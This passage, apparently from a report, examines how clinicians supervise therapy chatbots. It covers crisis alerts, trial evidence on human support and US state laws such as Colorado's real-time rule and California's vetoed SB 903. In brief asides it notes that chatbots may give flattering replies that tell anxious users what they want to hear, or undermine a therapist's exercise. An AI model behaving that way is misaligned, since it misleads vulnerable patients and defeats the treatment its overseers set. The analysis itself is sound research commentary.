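Pausing the chat and showing a crisis line works at any hour and needs no clinic staff. It also leaves Colin to call someone who doesn't know him, just after the chat has stopped. The Sona study gives some reason not to close the chat for long. In its first phase, 56 people who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm did not answer the phone and got crisis resources by email. Only 2 acknowledged the email, though others may have used it. Of the 56, 48 went back to the chatbot at least once. For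 many of them, the chatbot may have been the best remaining way to offer human help.

An alert to the treating clinician reaches someone who knows the patient's history and whom the patient is more likely to trust. Grow Therapy's coach combines such an alert with a pause and a crisis line. Most people whom Sona's team reached were already in treatment elsewhere (18 of 25 in the first phase and at least 44 of 73 in the second). Glasner and colleagues suggest that, where it is safe, involving the existing provider may be better than sending emergency services. With an adjunct tool, the clinic knows from the start who that provider is. But Ferris may not see an alert in time, because she sleeps, takes holidays and spends most of the day in sessions with her phone off.

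Sona's alerts went to a staffed team through a shared channel. The first clinician to take an alert marked it so that colleagues knew someone was responding. Software then kept prompting that clinician until they recorded the outcome.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the first questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Alerts delivered | All 81 | All 284 |
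| Average time to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The July average covers only the 91 alerts for which the researchers could calculate a time. The team added text messages in July, and these produced 28 of the 98 successful contacts. Texting probably helped, but people in the July group had to have symptoms to join, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

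Software and staff responded quickly, but most people still didn't speak to a clinician. If the same 42% applied to the earlier example, the detector would catch 45 of the 50 emergencies and the team would reach about 19 of those people. This is a rough estimate, since people in acute danger might answer more or less often than Sona's participants. But a vendor that advertises 90% sensitivity is describing only how many emergencies the software detects.

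The last step can take a long time, as it did for the one person with current suicidal thoughts. The team tried phone, email and text after the first alert and got no reply. A month later the same person triggered another alert, answered by text and described concrete plans, but refused to make a safety plan (a written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts). The clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited, and the person denied any intent to die and stayed at home. The crisis service then followed up.

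Nights and weekends remain the hardest hours to cover. In July, Sona's team worked around the clock on weekdays, and the app gave its questionnaire only during those hours. 3 of 234 questionnaire alerts came at the weekend, compared with 8 of 50 alerts from conversations. Ferris's clinic could send the PHQ-9 on weekday mornings, but it can't choose when Colin writes. The safest arrangement is to show a crisis line immediately, send out-of-hours alerts to an on-call team that can open the patient's safety plan, and tell Ferris on the next working morning.

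### Whether a clinician must watch continuously

Ferris can open Colin's conversations at any time. One could argue that she should therefore have known what he wrote at 3 a.m., because she could have found the danger by reading his messages, and because a patient who knows his therapist can read them may reasonably believe she is doing so. Some experts stress close monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that continuous monitoring within trials, including staff review of conversations, is crucial for reducing immediate risk. Arthur Kleinman said he was most concerned about chatbots that human experts do not routinely monitor. Neither said that a treating clinician must watch every exchange live.

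Kabrel and colleagues ask that the software recognise acute risk, offer crisis resources and automatically alert a designated clinical contact, but they do not require the "human in the loop" to watch every exchange. They add that nobody has yet developed comprehensive, tested protocols for handling acute risk in this way.

They are right not to require live watching, because one person can't watch 20 patients around the clock. If it were required, Ferris would also have a reason to ask the vendor to remove her access, and she would then miss the errors she now finds before sessions. Only a service with a rota can provide continuous cover.

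The argument from patients' beliefs is harder to dismiss. One Sona participant respected the app more after a clinician called, because it meant what they told the AI was "in a way, being monitored". Someone who believes this may write to the chatbot in a crisis and wait for someone to respond. Ferris is not at fault for being asleep at 3 a.m. unless she let Colin think someone was reading his messages or agreed to be the only contact for overnight alerts. Once she opens an alert, she has to act on it. If she already knows that a patient is at high risk, she shouldn't rely on a detector and an inbox, whatever a court might later require of her.

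### What service agreements can promise

A clinic needs one agreement with the vendor and another with the patient. If the vendor promises to "respond within 15 minutes", that could mean an automatic message, a clinician opening the alert, the first phone call or an actual conversation. Sona's average of about 11 minutes was the time to the first contact attempt, and the slowest took 58 minutes. The vendor agreement should set a maximum time for each stage, say which hours and holidays it covers, and name who takes over if the first person doesn't acknowledge the alert. It should also say who may contact relatives or the police, and how many times staff will try to reach the patient. Sona's protocol allowed up to three more calls over the next three days. The clinic can check these arrangements by sending a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

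Patients need a much shorter version, repeated when they may be at risk. Alison Darcy, founder of the company behind the chatbot Woebot, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Woebot deliberately overemphasized that it was not a crisis service and that nobody read messages in real time, and repeated this whenever it detected concerning language. Darcy reports that the company detected no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users, although a company can easily miss harm that happens after someone logs off.

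Sona's app warned people that a clinician might contact them, but some who remembered the warning were still surprised by the call. One of the seven people interviewed wanted a separate page about it at sign-up, outside the terms of service. Another had felt uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to an unexpected caller, and a third wanted to see how long the wait would be. Ferris could cover most of this in her first conversation with Colin about the chatbot. She would tell him that she reads some of his messages before their sessions and none at night. She would also tell him who will call if the software raises an alert, and which number to ring if he can't wait.

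## What human support adds to treatment outcomes

Ferris's clinic could ask whether adding the chatbot improves Colin's therapy, or whether the chatbot works better with Ferris's help. These are separate questions, though people often treat an answer to one as an answer to both. A chatbot could help patients finish their homework without needing supervision, and one that depended heavily on human help could still add nothing to weekly therapy.

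A person can also help a chatbot user by supporting the patient or supervising the chatbot. Support motivates the patient because someone asks how the exercises are going, encourages the patient to continue and notices if they stop. Supervision catches the chatbot's errors. The clinic's receptionist could support Colin by phoning every Friday to ask whether he had sent his five emails, but she probably wouldn't spot a chatbot reply that cancelled the experiment. A psychologist could protect Colin without ever speaking to him, by finding that reply and getting the vendor to fix the fault, but this wouldn't motivate him.

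Each question needs its own trial, in which chance decides who gets the extra help.

| Question | What every patient gets | What a random half also gets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot improve therapy? | Therapy with homework | The chatbot, to help with the homework |
| Does support improve the chatbot? | The chatbot | Calls from someone who encourages them but doesn't read the conversations |
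| Does supervision improve the chatbot? | The chatbot | A clinician who reads the conversations and corrects errors |

Support and supervision are hard to separate. If a clinician phones a patient to correct an AI tool's reply, the call might also encourage the patient. Researchers could measure the two effects separately by giving different groups of patients support, supervision, both or neither.

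### Adding a chatbot to group therapy

The most direct evidence on adding a chatbot to therapy comes from five NHS talking-therapy services. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied 244 patients in online group CBT. Their therapists offered everyone Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot turns the homework into a conversation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, with software to keep it on task. Of the patients, 150 used the app and the other 94 did their homework on worksheets. Both groups attended the same sessions. Limbic, which makes the app, employs some of the paper's authors.

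| Outcome | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 1.65 more |
| Share of sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropped out | 23 points lower |
| Reliable improvement | 21 points higher |
| Recovery (scores fell below the clinical threshold) | 25 points higher |
| Recovery with reliable improvement | 21 points higher |

These are large differences, but the patients chose their own group. Someone who downloads an extra app in the first week of therapy may already be more determined to get better. The researchers adjusted for starting symptoms, gender and sexuality but had no measure of motivation.

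Suppose 70% of highly motivated patients recover and 30% of the others do, whether they use an app or worksheets for homework. If 80% of app users but only 20% of worksheet users were highly motivated, 62% of app users would recover, compared with 38% of worksheet users. An app with no effect would then appear to raise recovery by 24 percentage points. Selection this strong may be unlikely, so the app could well account for part of the difference, but the study can't show how much.

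Early dropouts make the comparison even harder to interpret. A patient who left after the first session had little time to start using the app, so was more likely to count as a worksheet user. The same problem affects the finding that patients who completed more exercises in the app attended more sessions (a correlation of 0.46). Patients who stay for eight weeks have more time for exercises than patients who leave after two, which could explain at least part of the correlation that Habicht and colleagues present as a sign that the app helps.

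Use of the app fell quickly. In the first week, 79% of its users worked on the materials, but only 51% did in the third week and 19% in the sixth. If the app caused the whole rise in recovery, most of its effect must have come early. The company estimates that the app generates £228 of value per patient, assuming that it caused all of the difference in reliable recovery.

A fairer test would offer the app to randomly chosen therapy groups and compare everyone in those groups, including people who didn't use it, with everyone in the other groups. If the app really raised recovery by 25 percentage points among the 61% who used it, recovery in the groups offered it would be about 15 points higher. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% would take roughly 170 patients in each arm, and somewhat more because patients in the same therapy group affect one another. That seems feasible for services that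 enrolled 244 patients in about four months.

Habicht and colleagues called for a randomised trial, but none that adds a generative chatbot to continuing human therapy seems to have appeared yet. Evidence from older apps is somewhat encouraging. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which apps for use between sessions improved the results of usual treatment for depression and anxiety.

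*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar combination for university students in Romania. Students with moderate symptoms attended four weekly group sessions based on CBT and could use a chatbot between sessions. Of 37 eligible students, 19 started and 17 finished. Their average anxiety score (GAD-7) fell from 10.2 to 7.2, but depression and social anxiety did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the sessions, the chatbot or symptoms easing on their own. Students were paid €10 for each session they attended, which may have increased attendance.

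Tulbure and colleagues' claim that engagement with the chatbot was substantial has mixed support. The typical student was active on 23 days but sent only 15 messages in total. In a group interview, some students said they valued having someone to write to at midnight. Others found the chatbot repetitive because it often advised them to breathe, and students tended to prefer the group meetings.

The therapists could read only the conversations that students shared or flagged as inappropriate. Students shared about 31 conversations, but one person shared 26 of them, so the therapists saw about five from the other 16 students. The researchers report no inappropriate replies, but this mostly means no student flagged one. An anxious student would be unlikely to flag a reply that told them what they wanted to hear.

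*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a London trial of the chatbot Wysa, used before therapy rather than alongside it. The trial randomly assigned patients on a waiting list to get Wysa or go without. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 patients took part and 30 were lost to follow-up, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But randomisation should have put keen patients in both groups, and Wysa users did not show the large advantage that Limbic's app users had.

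### A chatbot with people around it

None of these studies varied the amount of human help. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) did not vary it either, although many readers could take its title as a claim about what human support adds. The study evaluated an anxiety programme from ieso Digital Health, a company that provides typed CBT to NHS patients and that ran the study itself.

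The 299 participants had up to nine weeks to complete six modules on their phones. Software interpreted what they typed and chose replies, most of which clinicians had written in advance. The programme used generated text only in specific places, so its results may not apply to a chatbot that generates all of its replies.

A clinician assessed each participant before they started. Research coordinators then phoned them every two weeks and sent reminders to those who fell behind. Participants could ask to see a clinician at any time, and the study offered everyone a final appointment.

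Palmer and colleagues compared these participants with NHS patients of similar age, physical health and starting scores. The table shows the average fall on the GAD-7.

| Group | Everyone who started | Patients with enough treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ieso programme | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Face-to-face CBT | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Typed CBT with a therapist | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Waiting for treatment | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The paper's methods and tables list 299 people as having started the ieso programme. The abstract lists 99, probably because a digit is missing. Of these 299 people, 169 counted as having had enough treatment.

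The researchers tested whether the programme was "noninferior" to CBT, meaning not worse by more than a margin they chose beforehand, here 1.8 points. This requires the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to be below the margin. Among everyone who started, outcomes with the programme were 0.6 points worse than with face-to-face CBT (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.4), which met the requirement. They were 1.2 points worse than with typed CBT (0.4 to 2.0), so noninferiority was not shown because the interval extended past 1.8.

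The whole interval for the second result is above zero, so typed CBT did better than the programme, although Palmer and colleagues describe the result as approaching significance for noninferiority. The margin was also generous. Face-to-face patients improved by 4.1 points more than people on the waiting list, so a treatment could lose more than two-fifths of that benefit and still count as noninferior.

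The programme passed both tests among patients who'd had enough treatment, but "enough" was defined differently for each group. Programme participants had to finish at least half of the modules and the final questionnaires. The face-to-face group included anyone who'd had between two and twelve sessions, so it could include people who gave up after two. The researchers point out that the programme group's definition also excluded participants who recovered quickly and left, which would work against the programme.

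Without randomisation, other differences could matter too. Many participants had answered an advertisement for a digital programme, and they could earn up to £60 in vouchers, partly for completing modules, which NHS patients are not paid to do.

### What the 1.6 clinician hours include

Palmer and colleagues report that clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours (97 minutes) in sessions with each participant. The numbers of appointments and their average lengths show what this covers:

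- Assessments: 299 × 66 minutes = 19,734 minutes
- Review appointments during the programme: 47 × 32 = 1,504 minutes
- Final appointments: 173 × 44 = 7,612 minutes
- Total: 28,850 minutes ÷ 299 participants ≈ 97 minutes

The figure covers only these three kinds of appointment, so it excludes the coordinators' calls. If each participant had four ten-minute calls, that would add 40 minutes of staff time per participant, but no clinician time. The figure also excludes time spent on messages and on reviewing risk without the participant present.

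Assessments took up about two-thirds of the clinicians' time. Review appointments during the programme averaged only five minutes per participant, because 46 people had one and the rest had none. So coordinators provided the regular human contact during treatment, and most of it was support.

Supervision was more limited than the phrase "clinical oversight" might suggest. Staff learned about risk from questionnaire scores and their contact with participants, and the paper doesn't mention anyone routinely reading conversations. There may have been less need to read them because clinicians had written most of the replies. The study recorded ten software faults, mainly technical problems or failures to interpret what a participant had typed.

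A service could reasonably use these results to argue that a structured programme with coordinators can save clinicians' time. But every participant was offered the same support, so the results don't show how many calls to make, or whether to make any.

### Guided and unguided programmes

Researchers compared digital programmes with and without human support for years before generative chatbots existed. Werntz, Amado and colleagues (2023), in *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 31 meta-analyses covering 505 studies. Of the 45 comparisons, 22 significantly favoured programmes with human support, 4 favoured programmes without it and 19 showed no significant difference.

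The results were clearer for people who already had symptoms. In the 21 comparisons limited to this group, supported programmes did significantly better than unsupported ones in 12 and significantly worse in none. In the 24 comparisons open to anyone, supported programmes did better in 10 and worse in 4. People with few symptoms have less room to improve, and may also need less encouragement.

Counting significant results doesn't show how much support helps. In one meta-analysis of 66 trials, smartphone apps with professional guidance reduced depression by 0.48 standard deviations, and apps without it by 0.23. Another, of 18 trials, found the reverse, with reductions of 0.14 for apps with feedback from a person and 0.47 for apps without it. Comparisons like these can mix the effect of support with differences between the apps and their users. Werntz and colleagues also rated more than half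 of the meta-analyses as low quality.

Some trials avoid this problem by keeping the programme the same. *Web-Based, Human-Guided, or Computer-Guided Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in University Students* randomly assigned 801 Dutch students to human guidance, computer guidance or usual care. In *Evaluation and Future Challenges in a Self-Guided Web-Based Intervention*, two groups used the same programme, but only one could ask trainee therapists questions by chat. Researchers could use either design to study a generative chatbot.

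Four of the meta-analyses in Werntz's review examined whether the supporter's training affected outcomes. Three found no significant difference between experienced clinicians and people with less training, such as students. The fourth found that programmes worked better with therapists than with administrative staff.

Most of these programmes gave patients material that someone had written and checked beforehand, so the supporter seldom had to judge whether the software's advice was right. Anyone supervising a generative chatbot does have to judge that, so these results don't show that an untrained person could supervise one.

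### Why a weekly call can help

David Mohr, Pim Cuijpers and Kenneth Lehman argued in *Supportive Accountability* (2011) that patients keep going with a digital programme partly because they expect to account for their progress to another person. The patient has to see that person as trustworthy, kind and competent. The two should also agree on clear expectations, preferably about what the patient will do rather than the results.

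Suppose Colin has agreed to send five emails, reading each only once before he sends it, and by Sunday he has sent two. If he knows that Ferris will ask about it on Tuesday, he may send the other three on Monday. If his phone reminds him, he can dismiss the notification without explaining himself to anyone. Accountability can also backfire, because he may cancel the appointment if he expects Ferris to be disappointed.

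The theory predicts that people who are already highly motivated need less support. Volunteers for an app study may be more motivated than ordinary patients, so a trial could find little benefit from weekly calls even if those calls would keep many clinic patients from giving up.

It also helps explain why a coordinator or student can sometimes do as well as a therapist. Colin needs to believe that his supporter understands the programme and cares whether he does it, and the supporter doesn't need a psychologist's licence for that. So a clinic could ask a coordinator to phone patients and leave Ferris time to check conversations, as long as the coordinator knew when to call Ferris.

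### A fully automated chatbot

Kuta and colleagues tested chatbots with no human support. They randomly assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to use ChatMind, use ChatGPT or only complete questionnaires. ChatMind uses a short, solution-focused therapy. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. The researchers recruited some participants through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company.

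PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires only, and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant, though the ChatGPT comparison was exploratory. Both were also smaller than the paper's threshold for a meaningful change, roughly 3.3 points. Anxiety, wellbeing and a second measure of depression did not improve significantly. ChatMind was not significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, but the trial was too small to detect a modest advantage.

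Completion rates for ChatMind and ieso don't show whether human support helps people finish a programme. Only 39% of the ChatMind group, which had no human support, completed all nine sessions. Coordinators phoned ieso's participants, and 113 of the 299 (38%) reached the last module. But the ieso programme was three times as long, had 16 sessions instead of nine, and enrolled people with an anxiety disorder, some of whom could leave for therapy with a person whenever they liked. In Kuta's own trial, 62% of the ChatGPT group reported completing every conversation, also without human support, so convenience and format may matter as much as encouragement.

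The symptom scores also leave the effect of human support unclear. Anxiety fell by about 2 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment, and by 3.5 points more in the ieso programme. The 1.5-point difference could reflect the human support, the longer programme, the more anxious participants or the lack of randomisation in ieso's study. Only a trial that gave everyone the same chatbot could separate these explanations.

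### Has anyone tested supervision itself?

In a Swedish trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) placed 263 adults in a nine-week online programme or on a waiting list. Participants in the programme received weekly feedback that a language model had drafted and a psychologist had reviewed, feedback from a therapist, or no feedback.

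In one trial, symptoms did not differ significantly between people who got AI feedback and those who got human feedback. But the trial stopped early, with just over half the planned number of participants, and did not establish that AI feedback was noninferior. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.62 to 5.91 points on a 68-point scale, beyond the noninferiority margin of 3.32 points in both directions.

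The psychologist reviewed every AI message and changed none of them, so participants received the same words they would have received without the review. The model may have made no errors worth correcting, or the psychologist may have missed some, as doctors did in experiments with planted errors. The 88 participants received at most nine messages each, or 792 in total. If serious errors were as rare as the corrections in the Therabot trial, at about one in 2,000 messages, there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that none occurred.

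To compare people who believed a human was writing to them with people who believed an AI was, the researchers also misled some participants about the source of their feedback. Before treatment, participants thought human feedback more credible, but their belief about the source had no detectable effect on their symptoms or their relationship with whoever wrote the feedback. If accountability to a person matters, those who believed a human was writing to them should have done better, so the result counts somewhat against the theory. But each of the four feedback groups had only about 44 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Participants in every group also knew that researchers were following their progress.

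This trial can show what feedback adds to an online programme, but not what the psychologist's review adds to AI feedback, because no participants received AI feedback without that review. Other trials have different gaps. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compares a chatbot with human therapists, and the Therabot trial compared a waiting list with a chatbot whose conversations were read by staff.

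Pooling such trials doesn't solve the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). They recorded whether each study included "human assistance", but counted studies in which someone had only introduced the chatbot. They classified one study as assisted based on a picture of a person helping an older participant. They also excluded trials in which the comparison group used a chatbot, which would have ruled out any trial comparing the same chatbot with and without supervision.

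No published trial seems to have randomly assigned patients to use the same generative tool with or without clinician supervision. Grow Therapy's reviewers corrected faults in its chatbot, but nobody has shown how much such corrections improve patients' health. Scult and colleagues suggest that having clinicians review every output could even reduce safety.

Supervision is harder to test in a trial than support because it is partly meant to prevent rare but serious harm. A trial of weekly support calls would need about 100 patients in each group to detect a two-point benefit on the GAD-7, assuming that changes in score have a standard deviation of 5 points. If serious harm affected 2 in 1,000 patients without supervision and 1 in 1,000 with it, a trial of supervision would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

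Researchers could start with more common errors. Suppose the chatbot led 20% of anxious patients to abandon an exercise their therapist had set, and a clinician who read the conversations could reduce that to 10%. About 200 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Both groups would still need crisis alerts and a treating clinician, and would differ only in whether someone like Ferris read the conversations between sessions and corrected any errors she found.

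## Legal limits, professional duties and patient consent

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws on what therapists may delegate to AI, without waiting for trials of supervision. These laws differ on whether a clinician's approval is enough to make a task acceptable. Ferris could legally give Colin the clinic's chatbot in one state but risk her licence by doing so in another.

### What US states let clinicians delegate

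Nevada's law is among the strictest. The National Law Review reports that psychotherapists there can generally use AI only for administrative tasks, and that companies can't offer AI mental health chatbots. Utah expressly permits such chatbots if they disclose that they are AI.

| State | What a clinician may use AI for | What companies may offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Administrative tasks, with few exceptions | No AI mental health chatbots |
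| Illinois | Support tasks; treatment plans and recommendations that a clinician approves; no detection of emotions or mental states | Psychotherapy only from a qualified professional |
| Colorado | Support tasks; treatment plans and recommendations that a clinician approves; therapeutic conversation only with the clinician taking part live | Chatbots, if nobody presents them as a therapist |
| Maine | Treatment plans and recommendations that a clinician approves; no independent clinical decisions | Psychotherapy only from a qualified professional |
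| Rhode Island | With limited exceptions, nothing that would "determine" recommendations or treatment plans | Psychotherapy only from a qualified professional |

Suppose a model drafts a treatment plan for Colin and Ferris corrects it before using it. Illinois, Colorado and Maine allow this, but Nevada generally does not. In Rhode Island, it may depend on what "determine" means. A model probably determines the plan if it picks one option and leaves Ferris to sign, but arguably not if it lists three options for her to choose from.

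The states that accept a clinician's approval are relying on a check that often failed in experiments with planted errors. Colorado's act doesn't define review or approval, or set a minimum time for either, so a signature after 40 seconds might satisfy its wording.

Illinois also forbids clinicians to let AI detect emotions or mental states, even if they approve the result. A House committee added this ban to the bill, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). The ban makes sense for software that claims to read moods from faces or voices. But a program that scans a patient's messages for suicidal thoughts is also detecting a mental state, so a literal reading would prohibit the alerts that bring a human to a patient in danger. Using software to score a PHQ-9 is easier to defend, because the patient reports the symptoms and the software only adds up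 the answers. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and a clinic that switched off its alerts to avoid them would put its patients at greater risk.

For therapy by video, the law of the state where the patient is during the session usually applies, so a therapist with patients in different states may have to follow several sets of rules. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

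### Colorado's real-time rule

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* prohibits clinicians from letting AI engage in therapeutic communication with a client without "synchronous, real-time interaction" between clinician, AI and client. Clinician and client must both participate actively at the same time, and the act expressly excludes reviewing an exchange afterwards.

The act defines therapeutic communication broadly. The term covers any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that amounts to psychotherapy, including guidance meant to improve mental health, feedback on behaviour, and emotional support or reassurance for someone in distress. The definition excludes general wellness education.

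Sources disagree on when the rule took effect. Sullivan (2026), in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*, gives 3 June 2026, but that is the day the governor signed the act. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), gives 12 August. Under its terms, the act could take effect only after a ninety-day period in which opponents could petition for a referendum.

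If Colin were in Colorado, the rule would matter on Thursday evening, when he tells the chatbot that the month-end payroll run is different. The chatbot asks what evidence he has and helps him write a more balanced thought. This exchange fits the definition well because his psychologist's clinic supplied the tool and the exchange is meant to reduce his anxiety. Ferris would have to be in the chat with him. Reading the transcript before Tuesday's session would not satisfy the rule, and neither would software that flagged the conversation for her.

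Prior approval is harder to classify. If a model drafts a reply and Ferris edits it and sends it under her own name, she is arguably the one communicating with Colin. The draft would then need only the approval the act requires for recommendations and treatment plans.

The act also has an exception that may cover the chatbot. Its restrictions on clinicians do not apply to technology that provides self-help, therapeutic homework, journaling, mood monitoring or similar help. To qualify, the tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders and must clearly disclose that it is no substitute for clinical care.

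The disclosure is easy to add. It is much less clear whether the chatbot treats a disorder, since Colin's homework is part of his treatment for anxiety. Ferris could argue that she is treating him and the chatbot merely prompts him to fill in a form, and that if all homework counted as treatment, the words "therapeutic homework" in the exception would mean almost nothing. That argument is convincing if the tool prompts Colin to record what he predicted and what happened. It is weaker if the tool composes its own answers to his worries, and weaker still once he has spent an hour telling it about his father. It would also be weaker if the vendor advertised the product as a treatment for anxiety.

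If the chatbot falls under the exception, the act doesn't require Ferris to read any of its conversations, but otherwise she has to be present for all of them. Retrospective review and monitoring by exception are the forms of supervision that best suit between-session chatbots, but they don't help her comply in either case.

The exception also covers behavioural health technology that the FDA has cleared, but again only if the product doesn't treat a disorder. Rejoyn is cleared to treat depression. Read literally, the exception therefore favours a wellness app untested in trials over a product that a regulator has examined, although a clinician could still argue that Rejoyn's fixed lessons are not AI communicating with a patient.

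Colorado does let clinicians help test AI under an ethics board's oversight, if nobody offers the system to consumers or uses it for therapy outside the study. A trial comparing supervised with unsupervised chatbots could therefore go ahead there.

The act lets clinicians use AI for administrative tasks, and also to draft therapy notes, collect intake questionnaires and track progress, as long as they take responsibility for reviewing the output. Colorado House Democrats, who supported the act, described it more narrowly, as limiting AI to administrative tasks.

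### The dispute over California's SB 903

California nearly enacted a similar law. State senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The final text of SB 903, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), would have stopped companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. It would also have required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage. AI's therapeutic conversations with patients would have needed the same review and approval, unless the FDA had cleared the tool for that use.

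Unlike Colorado's act, the bill did not specify when the clinician had to review a conversation. Ferris might have complied by reading Colin's chats before each session, or she might have had to approve every reply before he saw it. The June version had been stricter and banned detecting emotions outright. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) shows that the ambiguity arose in July, when an amendment put the words "without review and approval by a licensed professional" in front of the whole list of prohibitions.

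The bill's sponsors were associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, together with the union that complained about Kaiser's triage. They argued that companies were selling "AI therapists" that resemble clinical care and can't reliably recognise a crisis. Their best argument is that psychotherapy should be tied to people a licensing board can discipline. Colin can report Ferris to a board that could suspend her, but no board licenses a chatbot. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists that board's position as "support if amended".

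Padilla and his supporters also hoped to protect professionals from losing work to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, so both sides had money at stake. Benjamin Eichert of the union told the newspaper that AI had spread fastest in intake and triage.

Opponents included TechNet, the telehealth company Teladoc, and the state's hospital and medical associations. The two associations argued that a new ban was redundant because existing law already prohibits anyone without a licence from offering therapy. They also feared that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. Both sides mentioned a shortage of clinicians. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, while TechNet used the shortage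 to argue against giving clinicians more to approve.

The final version made some concessions to opponents. It would have allowed software to book appointments without approval, and also to give patients a standard questionnaire, score it and send the score to a clinician. It would have required approval only when software used the answers to judge how urgently someone needed care or what kind of care they needed.

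Newsom still vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in the National Law Review, he objected that it would "limit a clinician's use of tools", partly by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

A determination that is routine for the clinic can still be wrong for the patient. The governor's objection is stronger for services that handle many questionnaires. A service that receives 500 a day would need 25 hours of clinicians' time daily to spend three minutes on each. A narrower bill could let software move patients to faster or more intensive care on its own and require a clinician's approval only before it offers someone less care or none.

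Newsom invited a narrower version of SB 903, and Padilla has said he will reintroduce the bill. The next session convenes on 7 December 2026. Both houses passed SB 903 with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare.

### What changes in California in January 2027

Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to health care generally. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises its duties. When AI output informs decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, clinics, health facilities and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgment. They may not use AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. The law exempts scheduling and reminders.

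A clinician can approve a plan without thinking about it, so approval alone does not show independent judgment. If Ferris wrote down her own view before opening the draft, she would have evidence that she had exercised independent judgment.

How AB 1979 applies to chatbots that patients use between sessions is less certain. A regulator could decide that a chatbot guiding Colin through a thought record is independently doing a therapist's job. The clinic could defend itself much better if Ferris had set the exercise, read some of the conversations and kept the power to stop it than if nobody had read a transcript. Violations of AB 1979 count as unprofessional conduct, so licensing boards can act on them.

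From the same date, SB 503 requires developers of clinical decision software to give clinics a statement of its intended uses and foreseeable risks, and information about its training data and performance. Ferris can't inspect a model herself, so these documents could help her decide whether to accept it. But the requirement may not cover a chatbot that only prompts exercises, because such a chatbot may not count as aiding clinical decisions.

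### Device rules and payment

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder, while the FDA does not review most low-risk wellness products. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore be subject to different rules if one is marketed as a treatment for generalised anxiety disorder and the other as help with everyday stress.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. In one hypothetical case, the members discussed what evidence and monitoring a prescription chatbot for adults with depression would need.

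In July 2026 the FDA selected participants for TEMPO, a pilot for digital health devices used in certain Medicare treatments. Under the pilot, the agency can choose not to enforce some requirements, including clearance before sale, while manufacturers collect data from patients. This permission does not mean the FDA has found a product safe and effective, and clinics should not tell patients that it does.

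Payment rules can make supervision more or less likely. Since 2025, Medicare has paid clinicians to supply certain FDA-cleared digital mental health devices as part of their own treatment plan. It also makes a separate monthly payment when they spend at least 20 minutes managing the patient's use. This payment covers some of the time that clinics often fail to provide, but it doesn't apply to chatbots without clearance, like Colin's. From January 2027, Colorado will prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy.

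### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than the American statutes to describing what a supervisor needs. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The act names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could plausibly include reading time, although the act does not specify how many hours.

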